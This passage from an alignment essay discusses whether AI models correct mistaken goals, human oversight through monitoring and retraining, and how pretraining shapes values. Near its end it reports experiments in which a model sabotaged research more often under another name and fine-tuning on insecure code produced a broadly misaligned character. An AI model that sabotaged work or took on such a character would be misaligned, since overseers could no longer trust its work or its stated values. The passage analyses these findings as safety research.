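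The essay compares this to human evolution. People whose adrenaline rises during a mathematics test try to calm down, because the reaction interferes with something they want. They don't try to correct the way contraception separates sex from reproduction, even though evolution selected for reproduction. Pope had already objected to this kind of comparison in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, arguing that evolution shaped human learning only indirectly, through the genome, while developers train the whole network directly. This difference weakens the analogy, but the bridge example does not depend on the analogy.

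The argument is stronger for a model's final goals than for its beliefs about how to achieve them. Suppose a medical assistant's goal is for patients to recover, and it wrongly believes that long explanations help. Evidence that patients do better with shorter explanations would give it a reason to change, but not if giving long explanations were itself the goal. A reward model's length rule could produce either policy, and the two would look the same in training.

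People can supply the missing check by monitoring a model and retraining it when it misbehaves. The essay does not deny this, but argues that someone has to build and maintain that check, whereas the world corrects a bad calculation without anyone's help.

The most promising reply is that a model probably has a usable concept of human values from pretraining, before any rater compares two responses, because predicting human writing well requires representing what people value. Alignment training then only has to connect the model's behavior to that concept. This would also supply part of the missing outside check, because what people value is a fact about the world. A model with the goal of acting on human values could correct a mistaken idea of them as it would any other false belief, by reading, asking and observing. The Goodfire essay responds to this argument that developers would first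 have to instill that goal, cleanly enough for it to govern what the model does.

Some of the experiments support the reply. Three million tokens of advice would be very little text for learning ethics, but could be enough to bring out a concept the model already had. The insecure-code experiment also suggests that fine-tuning can switch a model between broad characters it learned in pretraining, since the code contained nothing about enslaving anyone.

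But pretraining also supplies the alternatives. A model that has a concept of honesty also has concepts of what raters like to hear and of how AIs behave in science fiction. In terms of the earlier calculation, pointing to the intended values might now take only 30 bits, but if 1,000 alternatives took 40 bits each, the odds between the intended values and the alternatives would be about even. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude Sonnet 4 treated the dilemmas as the opening of a dramatic story and reverted to how AIs act in such stories. In the research sabotage test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

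They also found a gap between knowing the intended values and adopting them. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Adding high-quality examples to the chat training did not close the gap, which remained in Claude Opus 4.5.
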